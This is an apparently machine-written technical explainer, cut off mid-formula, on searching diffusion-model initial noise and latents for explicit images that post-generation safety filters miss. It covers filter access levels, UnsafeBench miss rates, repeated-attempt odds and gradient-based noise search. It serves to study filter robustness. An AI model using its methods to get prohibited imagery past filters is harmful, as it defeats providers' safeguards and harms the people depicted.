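# Searching diffusion latents and initial noise for explicit images that safety filters miss

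## How latent diffusion makes an image and where the safety filter looks

Latent diffusion generates images by running a neural network on a compressed code for a picture instead of on its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and the text-to-image model families Stable Diffusion and FLUX both use it. Generation starts from random numbers. A network removes noise from them step by step until a clean code, called the latent, remains. A second network, the decoder, then turns the latent into a picture. Companies that offer such generators to the public usually run a safety filter afterwards, a classifier that scores the finished picture for prohibited content, such as sexual imagery, and blocks it if the score is too high.

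Normally nobody chooses the random numbers, but a person with the right access could choose them, or choose the latent directly. Whether that person could find explicit images that the filter scores as safe depends on the steps between the random numbers and the score.

### From the prompt to the final latent

When a user requests a harmless 512 by 512 pixel image, such as a bowl of lemons on a blue table, a text encoder first converts the words into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion v1 uses a fixed, pretrained encoder called CLIP, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The vectors then enter the denoising network through cross-attention, in which each position in the latent computes a weight for every text vector and takes in the weighted average. The prompt influences every denoising step this way. In the small "klein" version of FLUX.2, one transformer instead processes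 text and image representations jointly, according to *ImageTTS* (2026).

Next the program samples the initial noise, an array with the same shape as the latent, with each entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The denoising network was trained to predict the noise added in known amounts to latents of real images. During generation it makes the same prediction at each step, starting from pure noise. *LatentStore* (2026) puts the usual number of steps at 20 to 50, but some newer models need far fewer. For example, code on the page for *Tiny AutoEncoder for FLUX.2* runs FLUX.2 klein with four.

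What happens within a step depends on the sampler. The standard deterministic one comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, and practitioners call it DDIM. Write $z_T$ for the initial noise, $z_t$ for the latent at step $t$, $c$ for the encoded prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's noise prediction. The number $\alpha_t$ gives the proportion of signal in the mix. It is close to 0 at the start and reaches 1 at the end. Each step begins with a guess at the clean latent:

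$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

and then mixes that guess with slightly less noise than before:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

These two lines involve no randomness, so the steps together form one function, $z_0 = F(z_T, c)$, from initial noise and prompt to final latent. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) points out that the initial noise alone determines the image once the prompt and settings are fixed. The intermediate latents form the denoising trajectory.

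The general version of the update has one more parameter, $\sigma_t$, which sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is a new Gaussian array. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step recovers the deterministic sampler, while one particular positive setting gives the older random sampler, DDPM. Both use the same trained network, so the sampler can be chosen at run time.

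If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the starting array alone doesn't determine the image. The final latent depends on $z_T$ and on every later $\epsilon_t$, which for a 50-step run means about fifty more arrays. Someone who fixes only $z_T$ gets a different image from the same prompt each time. (If the program draws all its noise from one seeded random number generator, the run still repeats exactly, because the seed fixes the later noise too.) With the deterministic sampler, the same starting array gives the same image as long as the prompt and settings don't change. Song and colleagues found that an image's broad features survive even a change in the number of steps if the initial noise stays the same. They report that this does not hold for DDPM.

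FLUX uses flow matching, a newer variant of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. Generation then means solving an ordinary differential equation that carries the noise to a clean latent. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) describes FLUX as using the simplest solver, Euler's method, which repeatedly evaluates the velocity and moves a short distance along it. The result is still a fixed function of noise and prompt, unless someone deliberately adds randomness during generation.

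### The decoder, and how much smaller the latent is

The decoder $D$ turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass, $x = D(z_0)$. It is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Rombach and colleagues train separately, before the diffusion model. The encoder compresses a real image into a latent, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. Generating an image from text needs only the decoder. VAE training penalises perceptible differences between the original and the reconstruction, and an adversarial objective on small patches encourages realistic local texture. A slight further penalty keeps the latents roughly in the range of a standard normal distribution.

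Latent diffusion was designed to reduce the compute needed for image generation. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that no viewer notices, and the strongest diffusion models that worked directly on pixels had taken 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. An autoencoder can discard much of this detail once, with little compute, and leave the diffusion model to learn what pictures contain. CompVis lists the lost detail among Stable Diffusion's limitations. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, likewise describes its latent space as focused on perceptually relevant features at the expense of imperceptible noise. This loss matters to anyone trying to preserve a faint pattern through the decoder, which a later section covers.

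A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 in all. Stable Diffusion v1 shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and uses four channels, so its latent is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 values, 48 times fewer than the image. Later autoencoders have kept the latent's width and height and added channels.

| Latent at 512 × 512 | Values | Pixel values per latent value | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
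| 64 × 64 × 4 | 16,384 | 48 | Stable Diffusion v1 |
| 64 × 64 × 16 | 65,536 | 12 | FLUX.1 |
| 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 | 6 | FLUX.2 |

The channel counts for the two FLUX generations follow from *SeFi-Image* (2026), which describes a newer generator built on a fine-tuned FLUX.2 autoencoder. Qwen-Image-2.0 instead uses its own developers' VAE, an intermediate variant of the design described in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

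These ratios compare the number of values, not bits. A pixel value normally takes 8 bits and a latent value 16 or 32, so in storage the factor of 48 shrinks to 24 or 12. The number of values matters more to someone choosing the latent, because it determines how much they can adjust. Adjusting 16,384 values cannot produce every possible arrangement of 786,432 pixel values, so the decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. A search over latents can find an image that fools the filter only if the image is in that fraction. The trend in the table is therefore a concern, since FLUX.2's latent has eight times as many adjustable values as Stable Diffusion v1's.

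Some diffusion models have no decoder. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with two of them, DeCo and PixelGen, which denoise the red, green and blue values directly. The initial noise therefore has as many entries as the image. Pixel diffusion was long restricted to low resolutions or to chains of several models, but Lin and colleagues describe it as newly competitive. Any argument that relies on the decoder as a safeguard does not apply to these models.

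### The filter's place in the chain

The lemons are now an ordinary image, and the filter gets its turn. In the simplest arrangement it is a function $C$ that takes the pixels and returns a score $s = C(x)$. The provider sets a threshold $\tau$. If the score is above $\tau$ the image stays on the server, and otherwise the user receives it. Put together, the path from noise to score is

$$s = C(D(F(z_T, c))).$$

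A filter of this kind receives only the image $x$. It does not receive the noise, trajectory or latent that produced the image, so it cannot distinguish an image that arose by chance from one found by a search.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a filter that works much like this. It scores images for categories of content and blocks any that score above a set threshold. In the document's example, a customer asks for four images and gets two because the filter removed the others. Customers can adjust the threshold within limits. The strictest option in Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* blocks even images with a low score, so it removes the most images. Setting a threshold is always a compromise, since a lower one catches more prohibited images but also blocks more harmless ones, such as beach holiday photos.

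Stable Diffusion's optional safety checker also runs after generation. According to *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model card, the checker compares the generated image with a fixed list of concepts, each with a weight the developers set by hand.

Commercial systems tend to put other checks around this one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that refuses some prompts before generation begins, and a monitor that checks the input text and images, then the final image before the user sees it. The monitor is a multimodal model trained to reason about the prompt's intent as well as content policy. The card does not say whether the generator uses latent diffusion. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce violating images, which covers attacks through the prompt's wording. An attack through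 the choice of initial noise can use an innocent prompt, so a prompt check would not detect it.

### A seed is not a noise array

Many image programs let the user enter a seed, an integer that fixes the random number generator. The example code for FLUX.2 klein uses seed 0. Using the same seed again, with the same software and settings, produces the same noise and therefore the same picture. This gives the user only very limited control over the noise.

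Random number generators scramble their seeds on purpose, so seeds 41 and 42 give arrays that are no more alike than those from seeds 41 and 9,000,000. An array of 16,384 standard normal values has a length very close to 128, the square root of 16,384, and two independent arrays lie about 181 apart. Changing the seed by any amount therefore moves the starting point by about 181 units.

A person who can supply the array itself can add 0.01 to a single entry and leave the other 16,383 alone. The picture will usually change a little, perhaps in a highlight on one lemon, and the next change can build on that one. A person who can only set the seed has to keep drawing new arrays and save the best result. A 32-bit seed offers about 4.3 billion starting points, and *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which picking the best of several random draws, as judged by a quality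 score, improved images substantially. But each draw is independent, so earlier results don't help in choosing the next seed.

### Gradients, and three levels of knowledge about a filter

The gradient of a score shows how to change the editable noise array to raise that score. It has one number for each entry in the array, and each number measures how fast the score rises when that entry increases slightly.

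Eyring and colleagues illustrate this with a score unrelated to safety, the sum of one colour channel over the whole image minus the sums of the other two. Moving the noise a short way along the gradient of that score makes the picture a little redder or bluer. Ten steps were enough to change the colour of a car and then the background. They also kept the noise close to a typical random draw, so the picture still showed a car instead of becoming a flat sheet of colour.

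Computing the gradient takes the chain rule. Each function in the chain has a Jacobian, the matrix that says how each of its outputs changes when each input changes slightly. Write $R$ for the colour score. Then

$$\nabla_{z_T} R = J_F^{\top}\, J_D^{\top}\, \nabla_x R,$$

where $J_F$ belongs to the denoising and $J_D$ to the decoder. Software works through this product backwards, from score to noise, without ever writing out the enormous matrices, and gets all 16,384 numbers in one pass. It can do so only if it has the internals of every function in the chain. Someone who can merely run the generator and read off the colour score would have to nudge each entry separately, which means 16,384 extra images for a single gradient.

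Now replace the colour score with an image classifier, such as one that recognises lemons. What the outsider knows about the classifier matters much more here. With its weights, they can compute its gradient. If they see only its score, they can compare two pictures to learn which one it rates as more lemon-like, but each comparison requires generating an image. A yes-or-no answer gives even less information, because most small changes to the picture don't change the answer.

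The literature's terms for degrees of access usually refer to the generator. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack black-box if the attacker has only the generated images, grey-box if the attacker can also extract the intermediate outputs of denoising, and white-box if the attacker has the parameters, architecture and code. Access to the filter needs its own label, because a person can have every weight of an open generator and know nothing about the filter that a website runs after it.

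Real filters do not always fit into one level. Google Cloud will return safety scores for Imagen's images on request, but it rounds them to one decimal place, returns them only for images that passed, and withholds the scores of some sensitive filters. Rounding hides most small changes, since a score that rises from 0.16 to 0.24 is reported as 0.2 throughout. The code for Stable Diffusion's safety checker is public, but its developers hid the list of concepts to make reverse-engineering harder. When a service returns only a verdict, an outside user can't tell whether a released image scored just under the threshold or zero.

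## What counts as an explicit image that passes as safe

An explicit image passes as safe only if people applying the provider's written policy judge it prohibited and the safety filter scores it below its threshold. A program can check the score, but most of the difficulty is in the human judgment, which requires a written policy and people willing to look at the image.

Write $J(x)=1$ when the judges find an image $x$ prohibited and $J(x)=0$ when they find it allowed. A miss is then an image with

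$$J(x)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad C(x)<\tau,$$

and the two conditions together give four possible outcomes.

| | Filter's score is above the threshold | Filter's score is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the image prohibited | Correct block | Miss |
| People judge the image allowed | False alarm | Correct release |

The bowl of lemons is a correct release, and a beach photo that the filter blocks is a false alarm. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of prohibited images, so it depends on where the prohibited images came from. The same filter can have one miss rate on photographs from the web, another on pictures generated from ordinary prompts, and a much higher one on pictures found by searching for misses. A low miss rate alone doesn't make a filter good, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

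### Hard cases

A search can start from an explicit image and keep changing it to lower the filter's score, as the next section explains. It may lower a nudity score by putting clothes on the person. If the final image shows someone fully dressed, the filter is right to pass it, however explicit the starting image was. A researcher who looked only at the scores would wrongly count it as a miss.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) guarded against a similar mistake in *UnsafeBench*, a test of image safety classifiers. They took 40 realistic sexual or violent images that the classifiers recognised, made restyled and rearranged versions, and checked by hand whether the content had survived. They kept only 17 of the 40 originals, with their variations. Without the check, they could have counted many correct "safe" labels as errors.

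An image can also degrade until nobody can tell what it shows. Judges can't call such an image explicit, so it isn't a miss, even if it began as one. But a grainy image that people still recognise as explicit remains prohibited. Qu and colleagues gave their annotators a separate label for unidentifiable images and dropped 2,786 of 12,932 candidates because of it. Unidentifiable images also affect research on concept erasure, which alters a generator so that it stops producing something, such as nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a method that ruins its images gets a low flag rate "for the wrong reason".

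Whether a released medical image counts as a miss depends on the policy. Under a policy that exempts medical material, releasing an anatomically accurate illustration of a breast examination is correct, and blocking it is a false alarm. If the policy bans all nudity, releasing the same file is a miss. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model from the Chinese company Ant Group that receives the current policy as text along with the image. The model's training data include the same image with opposite labels under different rules.

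A nude oil painting is even harder to classify, because the policy may not make clear whether it is prohibited. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. They chose to judge the content and ignore the form, which is defensible, though a museum would choose a different rule. People also disagree when they apply the same rule. Across all types of content, agreement among the UnsafeBench annotators was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A claim that a filter missed an explicit image is therefore much stronger if every judge called the image prohibited than if two out of three did.

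Researchers often use whatever a detector flags as their definition of explicit instead of writing a policy. NudeNet, a popular open detector, looks for exposed body parts. The evaluation in *SHIFT* (2026) counts NudeNet's detections of feet, armpits and bellies alongside those of genitals, so an ordinary picture of a swimmer could count as several detections. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a classifier that grades images as neutral, low, medium or high, but somebody still has to decide which grades to prohibit.

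### A legal definition

The policy sometimes comes from law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to ban certain systems that generate intimate imagery from 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate point in the same article bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

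The regulation's explanatory text lists which body parts count. It excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, artistic nudes that don't realistically depict an identifiable person, and medical applications to which the person has consented. Realism depends on how the person looks, so a believable body in an absurd setting still counts.

A filter that processes only pixels can't apply this definition, because nothing in a picture shows whether the person shown agreed to it. One of two identical files can be legal and the other illegal. The EU's ban also differs from a typical company policy because it doesn't cover explicit pictures of invented people, which a provider may well prohibit. Such a picture can count as a miss under the provider's policy even though it falls outside the ban.

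The ban also applies to systems and their use, not to single images. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended to produce such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification. The explanatory text suggests safeguards that include content classifiers and filters, and providers have to allow for foreseeable ways around them. On this wording, one rare miss shouldn't put a provider in breach, but a method that anyone can repeat might. Deployers, who put a system to use, break the ban only if they use it for the prohibited purpose, including by getting around its safeguards.

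### Misses by chance and misses by design

An ordinary miss happens by accident. The generator produces an explicit picture, the filter gets it wrong, and nobody tried to fool anything.

Most research on deliberately fooling classifiers has instead studied small alterations. Someone takes an image that the classifier gets right and changes the pixel values, too slightly for a viewer to notice, until the classifier gets it wrong. The first condition is then easy to check, because the altered image looks the same as the original and keeps its true label.

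An unrestricted adversarial example is an image made from scratch, rather than by altering an existing one, that a classifier gets wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) introduced the idea. The researchers trained a generative network to produce images of a chosen class, used it to search for images that a classifier got wrong, and asked crowd workers what the images showed. An image counted only if it fooled the classifier and people still recognised the intended class. The images also reduced the accuracy of a certified classifier by 35.2%, even though the search had not used that classifier's design. A certified classifier has a mathematical guarantee against small alterations to a given image, but the guarantee doesn't cover images made from scratch.

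*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) gives a formal version. Let $f(x)_c$ be the classifier's confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and let $o(x)$ be the class that an ideal judge would assign. The image is an unrestricted adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_c f(x)_c \neq o(x).$$

The image has to be recognisable, but it doesn't have to look realistic. The definition includes slightly altered images and ordinary filter misses, so it covers far more images than the older one. However, researchers can no longer copy the correct label from a test set, so someone has to judge each new image.

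An image found by choosing the initial noise or the latent is an unrestricted adversarial example in this sense. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted adversarial examples on people, calls the literature imprecise and proposes a different definition, which compares each image with a reference image. This definition excludes images generated from scratch, so results based on it don't carry over directly to images from chosen noise.

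### Why a second classifier can't replace the judges

A second classifier can spare people the slow, unpleasant work of looking through thousands of explicit pictures, but its labels are unreliable if it makes the same mistakes as the filter.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 generated images, 1,000 are prohibited, and a filter misses 100 of those. A second classifier with a similar design also misses 80 of the 100, and it wrongly flags 90 harmless images that the filter released. A researcher who counts every image that the filter released and the second classifier flagged will report 110 misses. That total is close to the true 100, but 90 of the 110 images are harmless, and 80 of the real misses aren't counted.

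In practice, classifiers are likely to share errors because many of them share parts. Four of the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench take their image features from CLIP, the pretrained model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion v1 uses. Classifiers with different designs share fewer errors, but still share some. Q16, one of those four, and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, passed the same 58 hateful images as safe. Disagreement between classifiers is also hard to interpret. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* points out that two classifiers may detect the same content and differ only in how severe it has to be before they flag it.

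A second classifier is still useful for sorting images before people look at them. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of generators altered to stop producing nudity, five annotators labelled 2,000 images for each of ten methods. Their labels confirmed the automatic detectors' findings, but the study compared average rates across methods. A detector can get an average roughly right while being wrong about particular images, and a study of misses depends on the particular images. People judging the images also shouldn't know the filter's score. In a smaller test for *SHIFT*, two annotators looked for objects in 120 images per concept without knowing which version of the generator had made each one. A test of misses could hide the filter's scores in the same way.

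### What UnsafeBench measured

Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords related to unsafe content to search for real images in LAION-5B, a huge index of pictures from the web, and generated ones in Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two authors labelled each image, and a third joined in where they disagreed. After removing unidentifiable images, they had 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The 11 categories of unsafe content come from an OpenAI content policy and include sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm.

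The researchers tested five conventional classifiers, which are small models trained for moderation, and three classifiers based on vision-language models, which take an image together with a written instruction. They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct blocks}}{2\times\text{correct blocks}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the F1 scores for sexual content, leaving out Q16, which doesn't cover it:

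| Classifier | Type | Real images | Generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Conventional | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| MultiHeaded | Conventional | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | Conventional | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | Conventional | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
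| InstructBLIP | Vision-language | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |

Sexual content was one of the easier categories. Across all 11, GPT-4V scored 0.709, and the other two vision-language models scored about 0.55.

Five of the seven classifiers did worse on generated images. Training data probably explain some of this, since NudeNet and NSFW_Detector learned from real photographs, while MultiHeaded learned from generated pictures and did better on them. The researchers also found that many of the images the classifiers missed were in artistic styles. But images in a gallery of AI art also differ from images on the web in subject and taste, so the comparison can't show that generation itself causes the gap. In the conference version, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that the shift to generated images leads to "potential" degradation.

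F1 is also a poor guide to the miss rate. On hateful images, Q16 had a higher F1 score than GPT-4V (0.533 against 0.423), but it missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. A provider mainly worried about misses would still choose GPT-4V.

The researchers tested robustness by slightly altering images that a classifier had got right and measuring the share it still got right, which they called robust accuracy. Random noise barely affected the conventional classifiers, but alterations computed from a classifier's own gradients greatly reduced their accuracy. The most effective method left every conventional classifier with a robust accuracy of 0.3% or less. LLaVA and InstructBLIP did better, scoring between 47% and 71% under the same method. The researchers did not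 include GPT-4V in this test because its gradients aren't public.

| Average robust accuracy | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifiers | 0.299 to 0.507 | 0.290 to 0.444 |
| LLaVA and InstructBLIP | 0.563 to 0.725 | 0.634 to 0.666 |

These averages overstate the classifiers' robustness because they include the harmless random noise. Without it, NudeNet's average on real images falls from 0.299 to about 0.07. Six of the seven classifiers were less robust on generated images than on real ones.

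Robust accuracy is only an indirect measure of how easily someone can deliberately cause a miss. The researchers had the classifier's weights and could change any pixel. They started from correctly classified images in general, so the failures can include harmless images flagged as prohibited as well as prohibited images passed as safe. The test used small alterations of existing pictures, so it shows that these classifiers' scores are easy to change, but not that a generator can produce images that have this effect.

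Qu and colleagues improved LLaVA substantially by fine-tuning it on 80% of their own dataset. On the remaining 20%, it reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Its average robust accuracy rose to 0.952 on those images and to 0.912 on a separate set of generated images. These figures may be optimistic because nobody had yet designed an attack specifically against the fine-tuned model.

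In tests, generated images have passed open safety classifiers. Wei and colleagues list deliberate evasion of the safety checker as a known threat to diffusion models.

### Newer moderation models

GPT-4V and the conventional classifiers are old by now. *SingGuard* compares more recent models on UnsafeBench and on a separate set of pornographic images, giving each model only the picture. These are some of the F1 scores:

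| Model | UnsafeBench | Pornography set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.543 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.496 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.721 | 0.824 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 0.485 | 0.849 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.727 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.800 | 0.919 |

Ant Group ran this comparison on its own product, SingGuard, which it trained partly on UnsafeBench's training images, though not on the test images. Some of SingGuard's lead over the general-purpose models may come from this training on UnsafeBench's criteria for unsafe images. The results also don't establish that GPT-5.1 is worse at detecting unsafe images than GPT-4V was in 2024, because the instructions differed, and GPT-4V's own score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how Qu and colleagues worded the question. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer their makers' newest models.

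The pornography column is more relevant here, and its best F1 score is about 0.92. If there were as many misses as false alarms, roughly 8% of the pornographic images got through. The real figure could be higher or lower, because F1 doesn't separate the two errors.

Filters still make mistakes when the policy changes, so a clearly written policy does not guarantee that a filter will follow it. When Ant Group tested models on rules introduced only at test time, SingGuard answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

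### Repeated attempts

A small miss rate becomes a large one for somebody who can keep trying. Let $p$ be the chance that the filter misses a given prohibited image, and let $n$ be the number of such images that someone generates. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 independent draws, the probability of at least one miss is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. The expected number of misses is one, but 37% of such runs have none.

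| Miss rate | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a filter misses a tenth as many explicit images, finding one that passes takes roughly ten times as many attempts. At one image every few seconds, the search then takes about an hour instead of minutes.

The calculation assumes that every draw has the same 1% chance of a miss and that the draws are independent. Independence is reasonable for a single prompt with fixed settings, because each new seed gives independent noise. The equal chance is a weaker assumption, because some prompts probably lead to misses much more often than others. In an extreme case, the filter misses every image from one prompt in a hundred and none from the rest. The average miss rate is still 1%, but someone who picks a prompt at random and draws 100 images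 from it has only a 1% chance of seeing a miss. Variation between prompts can only lower the chance for a randomly chosen prompt, so 63% is the upper limit in that case, but someone who already knows a prompt with a high miss rate has a much better chance.

The formula also counts only prohibited images. If one in five generated images is explicit and the filter misses 1% of those, each generated image has a 0.2% chance of being a miss, and 100 generated images have an 18% chance of including at least one.

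The same arithmetic limits testing. Suppose a provider draws 2,000 prohibited images independently and its filter catches every one. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.15%, and at that rate a user who draws 100 images has a 14% chance of at least one miss. These figures all assume independent draws, so they don't apply to a search that uses each result to choose the next noise array. How much faster such a search finds a miss depends partly on how close the missed images lie to the blocked ones.

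## Searching over noise, denoising steps and final latents

Someone who wants a better picture from a latent diffusion model can adjust the initial noise, the latents partway through denoising, or the final latent just before the decoder. These options differ in how much they can change the picture, how much compute the search takes and how the search can fail. Most published searches try to improve image quality. A common target is the Aesthetic Score, a rating from 1 to 10 predicted by a network trained on people's ratings of pictures. Suppose the bowl of lemons scores 5.4 and the person who made it would like a 7.

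### From the score back to the noise

Write $R(x)$ for the aesthetic score of image $x$. As with the colour score earlier, software works backwards from $\nabla_x R$. Going back through the decoder gives the gradient for the final latent:

$$g_0 = J_D^{\top}\,\nabla_x R.$$

A search over final latents needs nothing more, so each update costs one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the decoder and the scoring network. (The decoder's Jacobian $J_D$ passes on some patterns much more strongly than others, which a later section covers.)

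To reach the initial noise, the gradient has to go back through the denoising steps as well. Step $t$ turns $z_t$ into $z_{t-1}$, and $J_t$ is its Jacobian. A small change $\delta$ to $z_t$ changes $z_{t-1}$ by $J_t\delta$, which changes the score by $g_{t-1}^{\top}J_t\delta$. The gradient for $z_t$ is therefore

$$g_t = J_t^{\top} g_{t-1},$$

and repeating this for all $T$ steps gives

$$g_T = J_T^{\top}\,J_{T-1}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}\,J_D^{\top}\,\nabla_x R.$$

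This is the earlier formula for the noise gradient with $J_F$ written out step by step. While computing the noise gradient, the software also computes the gradient for every intermediate latent.

Long runs cause two problems, one of which is memory use. Each $J_t$ depends on the values inside the denoising network at step $t$, so ordinary backpropagation stores those values for every step until the backward pass needs them. If one step took 4 GB, a 50-step run would take 200 GB. Gradient checkpointing avoids this by storing only the latents between steps, which are small, and running the network again when the backward pass reaches each step. This uses far less memory but doubles the forward computation.

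The other problem is that a long product of matrices tends to blow up or vanish. If every step stretched the gradient by 10%, fifty steps would make it 117 times longer. If every step shrank it by 10%, about 0.5% of its length would remain. Over four steps, the gradient would end up at 1.5 or 0.66 times its original length, which is easy to handle. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that gradients grew sharply as they went back through more steps. The paper measured the gradient for the network's parameters, not for the noise, but both contain the same product of Jacobians. Software can cap the length of an exploding gradient, but this doesn't correct its direction.

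### What a search can change at each place

The initial noise influences the whole image, including how many objects appear and where. *INITNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how early the network settles such things. With the same prompt, some noise arrays produced every object it named and others left one out. When a picture of a rabbit with a crown was going to lack the crown, the network's attention to the word "crown" was already weak in the first denoising step.

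Changing a latent partway through denoising keeps more of the original picture's composition and content than changing the initial noise. For this reason, Dou and colleagues optimised the latent at noise level 600, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise, to raise the Aesthetic Score. Over 40 prompts, the average score rose from 6.27 to 9.13.

A search can also cover the fresh noise that a random sampler adds at each step. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) optimise all of this noise together with the initial noise, which gives around 820,000 adjustable numbers for a 50-step run. They show that this can do at least as well as optimising the initial noise alone, because a deterministic run is the special case in which the added noise takes one particular value at each step. In their tests, the score also rose in fewer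 updates.

Nudging the latent once at each step while the image forms takes less computation, because a single run is enough. But the aesthetic score needs a finished picture, and halfway through there is only the estimate $\hat z_0$, which is often blurry. Dou and colleagues report average scores of 8.13 for UGD and 8.74 for FreeDoM, two methods of this kind. Tang and colleagues, however, found that a related method, loss-guided diffusion, scored 5.34 or lower, compared with 5.37 for unguided images.

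The strength of the nudges is hard to set. Guo and colleagues examined Attend-and-Excite, which nudges the latent so that neglected words in the prompt have more effect. Weak nudges left objects missing, while overly strong ones distorted the image. The best strength varied between noise arrays even for the same prompt. The initial noise is easier to control because it follows a known distribution, the standard normal, so software can check whether an edited array is still plausible. There is no known formula for the distribution of latents in the middle of a run, which the network has learned only implicitly.

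The same difficulty applies to the final latent, though this is an inference from how the model works, since none of these studies searched the final latent alone. No later denoising step can turn an odd latent back into a natural one. Small changes should mostly affect local colour and texture, such as the shine on a lemon. Moving the bowl to the other side of the table would mean changing thousands of numbers together, and a search that follows the gradient in small steps is unlikely to get there because the pictures in between are nonsensical. Large changes are likely to give the decoder latents unlike any it was trained on, and so produce artefacts.

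| Search acts on | What it can change | Each gradient goes back through | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | Composition, objects and appearance | Decoder and all denoising steps | Unstable gradients, or implausible noise that gives distorted or off-prompt images |
| Latents or added noise during denoising | Less of the composition the later it acts | Decoder and the steps after the change | Changes too weak to matter, or strong enough to distort the image |
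| Final latent | Mostly local colour and texture | Decoder only | Artefacts, or faint patterns that raise the score without improving the picture |

### Cheaper gradients

The simplest way to avoid a long product of Jacobians is to use a generator with one denoising step. Developers make these by distillation, training a new network to turn noise into a clean latent in one call, as a slower model does in many. ReNO, by Eyring and colleagues, searches the initial noise of such generators, including SD-Turbo and FLUX-schnell. The gradient then passes through only one denoising Jacobian, so it is unlikely to explode or vanish. Fifty updates take 20 to 50 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

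Eyring and colleagues report that earlier methods take 10 to 40 minutes per image. In their tests, one of these methods, DOODL, took 20 minutes and 40 GB of memory, while ReNO took 10 seconds and 10 GB with the same target. However, DOODL was running a 50-step model and ReNO a one-step version of it, so most of the difference comes from the choice of generator. People preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons.

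InitNO, by Guo and colleagues, saves time by computing its targets from attention weights in the first denoising step. These weights show whether each object in the prompt gets enough attention and whether two objects compete for the same area. The gradient goes through a single call of the network and doesn't involve the decoder. An aesthetic score can't be computed this way, because there is no picture to rate after one step of a 50-step run.

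InitNO also restricts the search to plausible noise. It learns a shift $\mu$ and a scale $\sigma$ for the sampled noise, so that $z_T' = \mu + \sigma z_T$, and adds a penalty for leaving the standard normal distribution. For each entry the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right),$$

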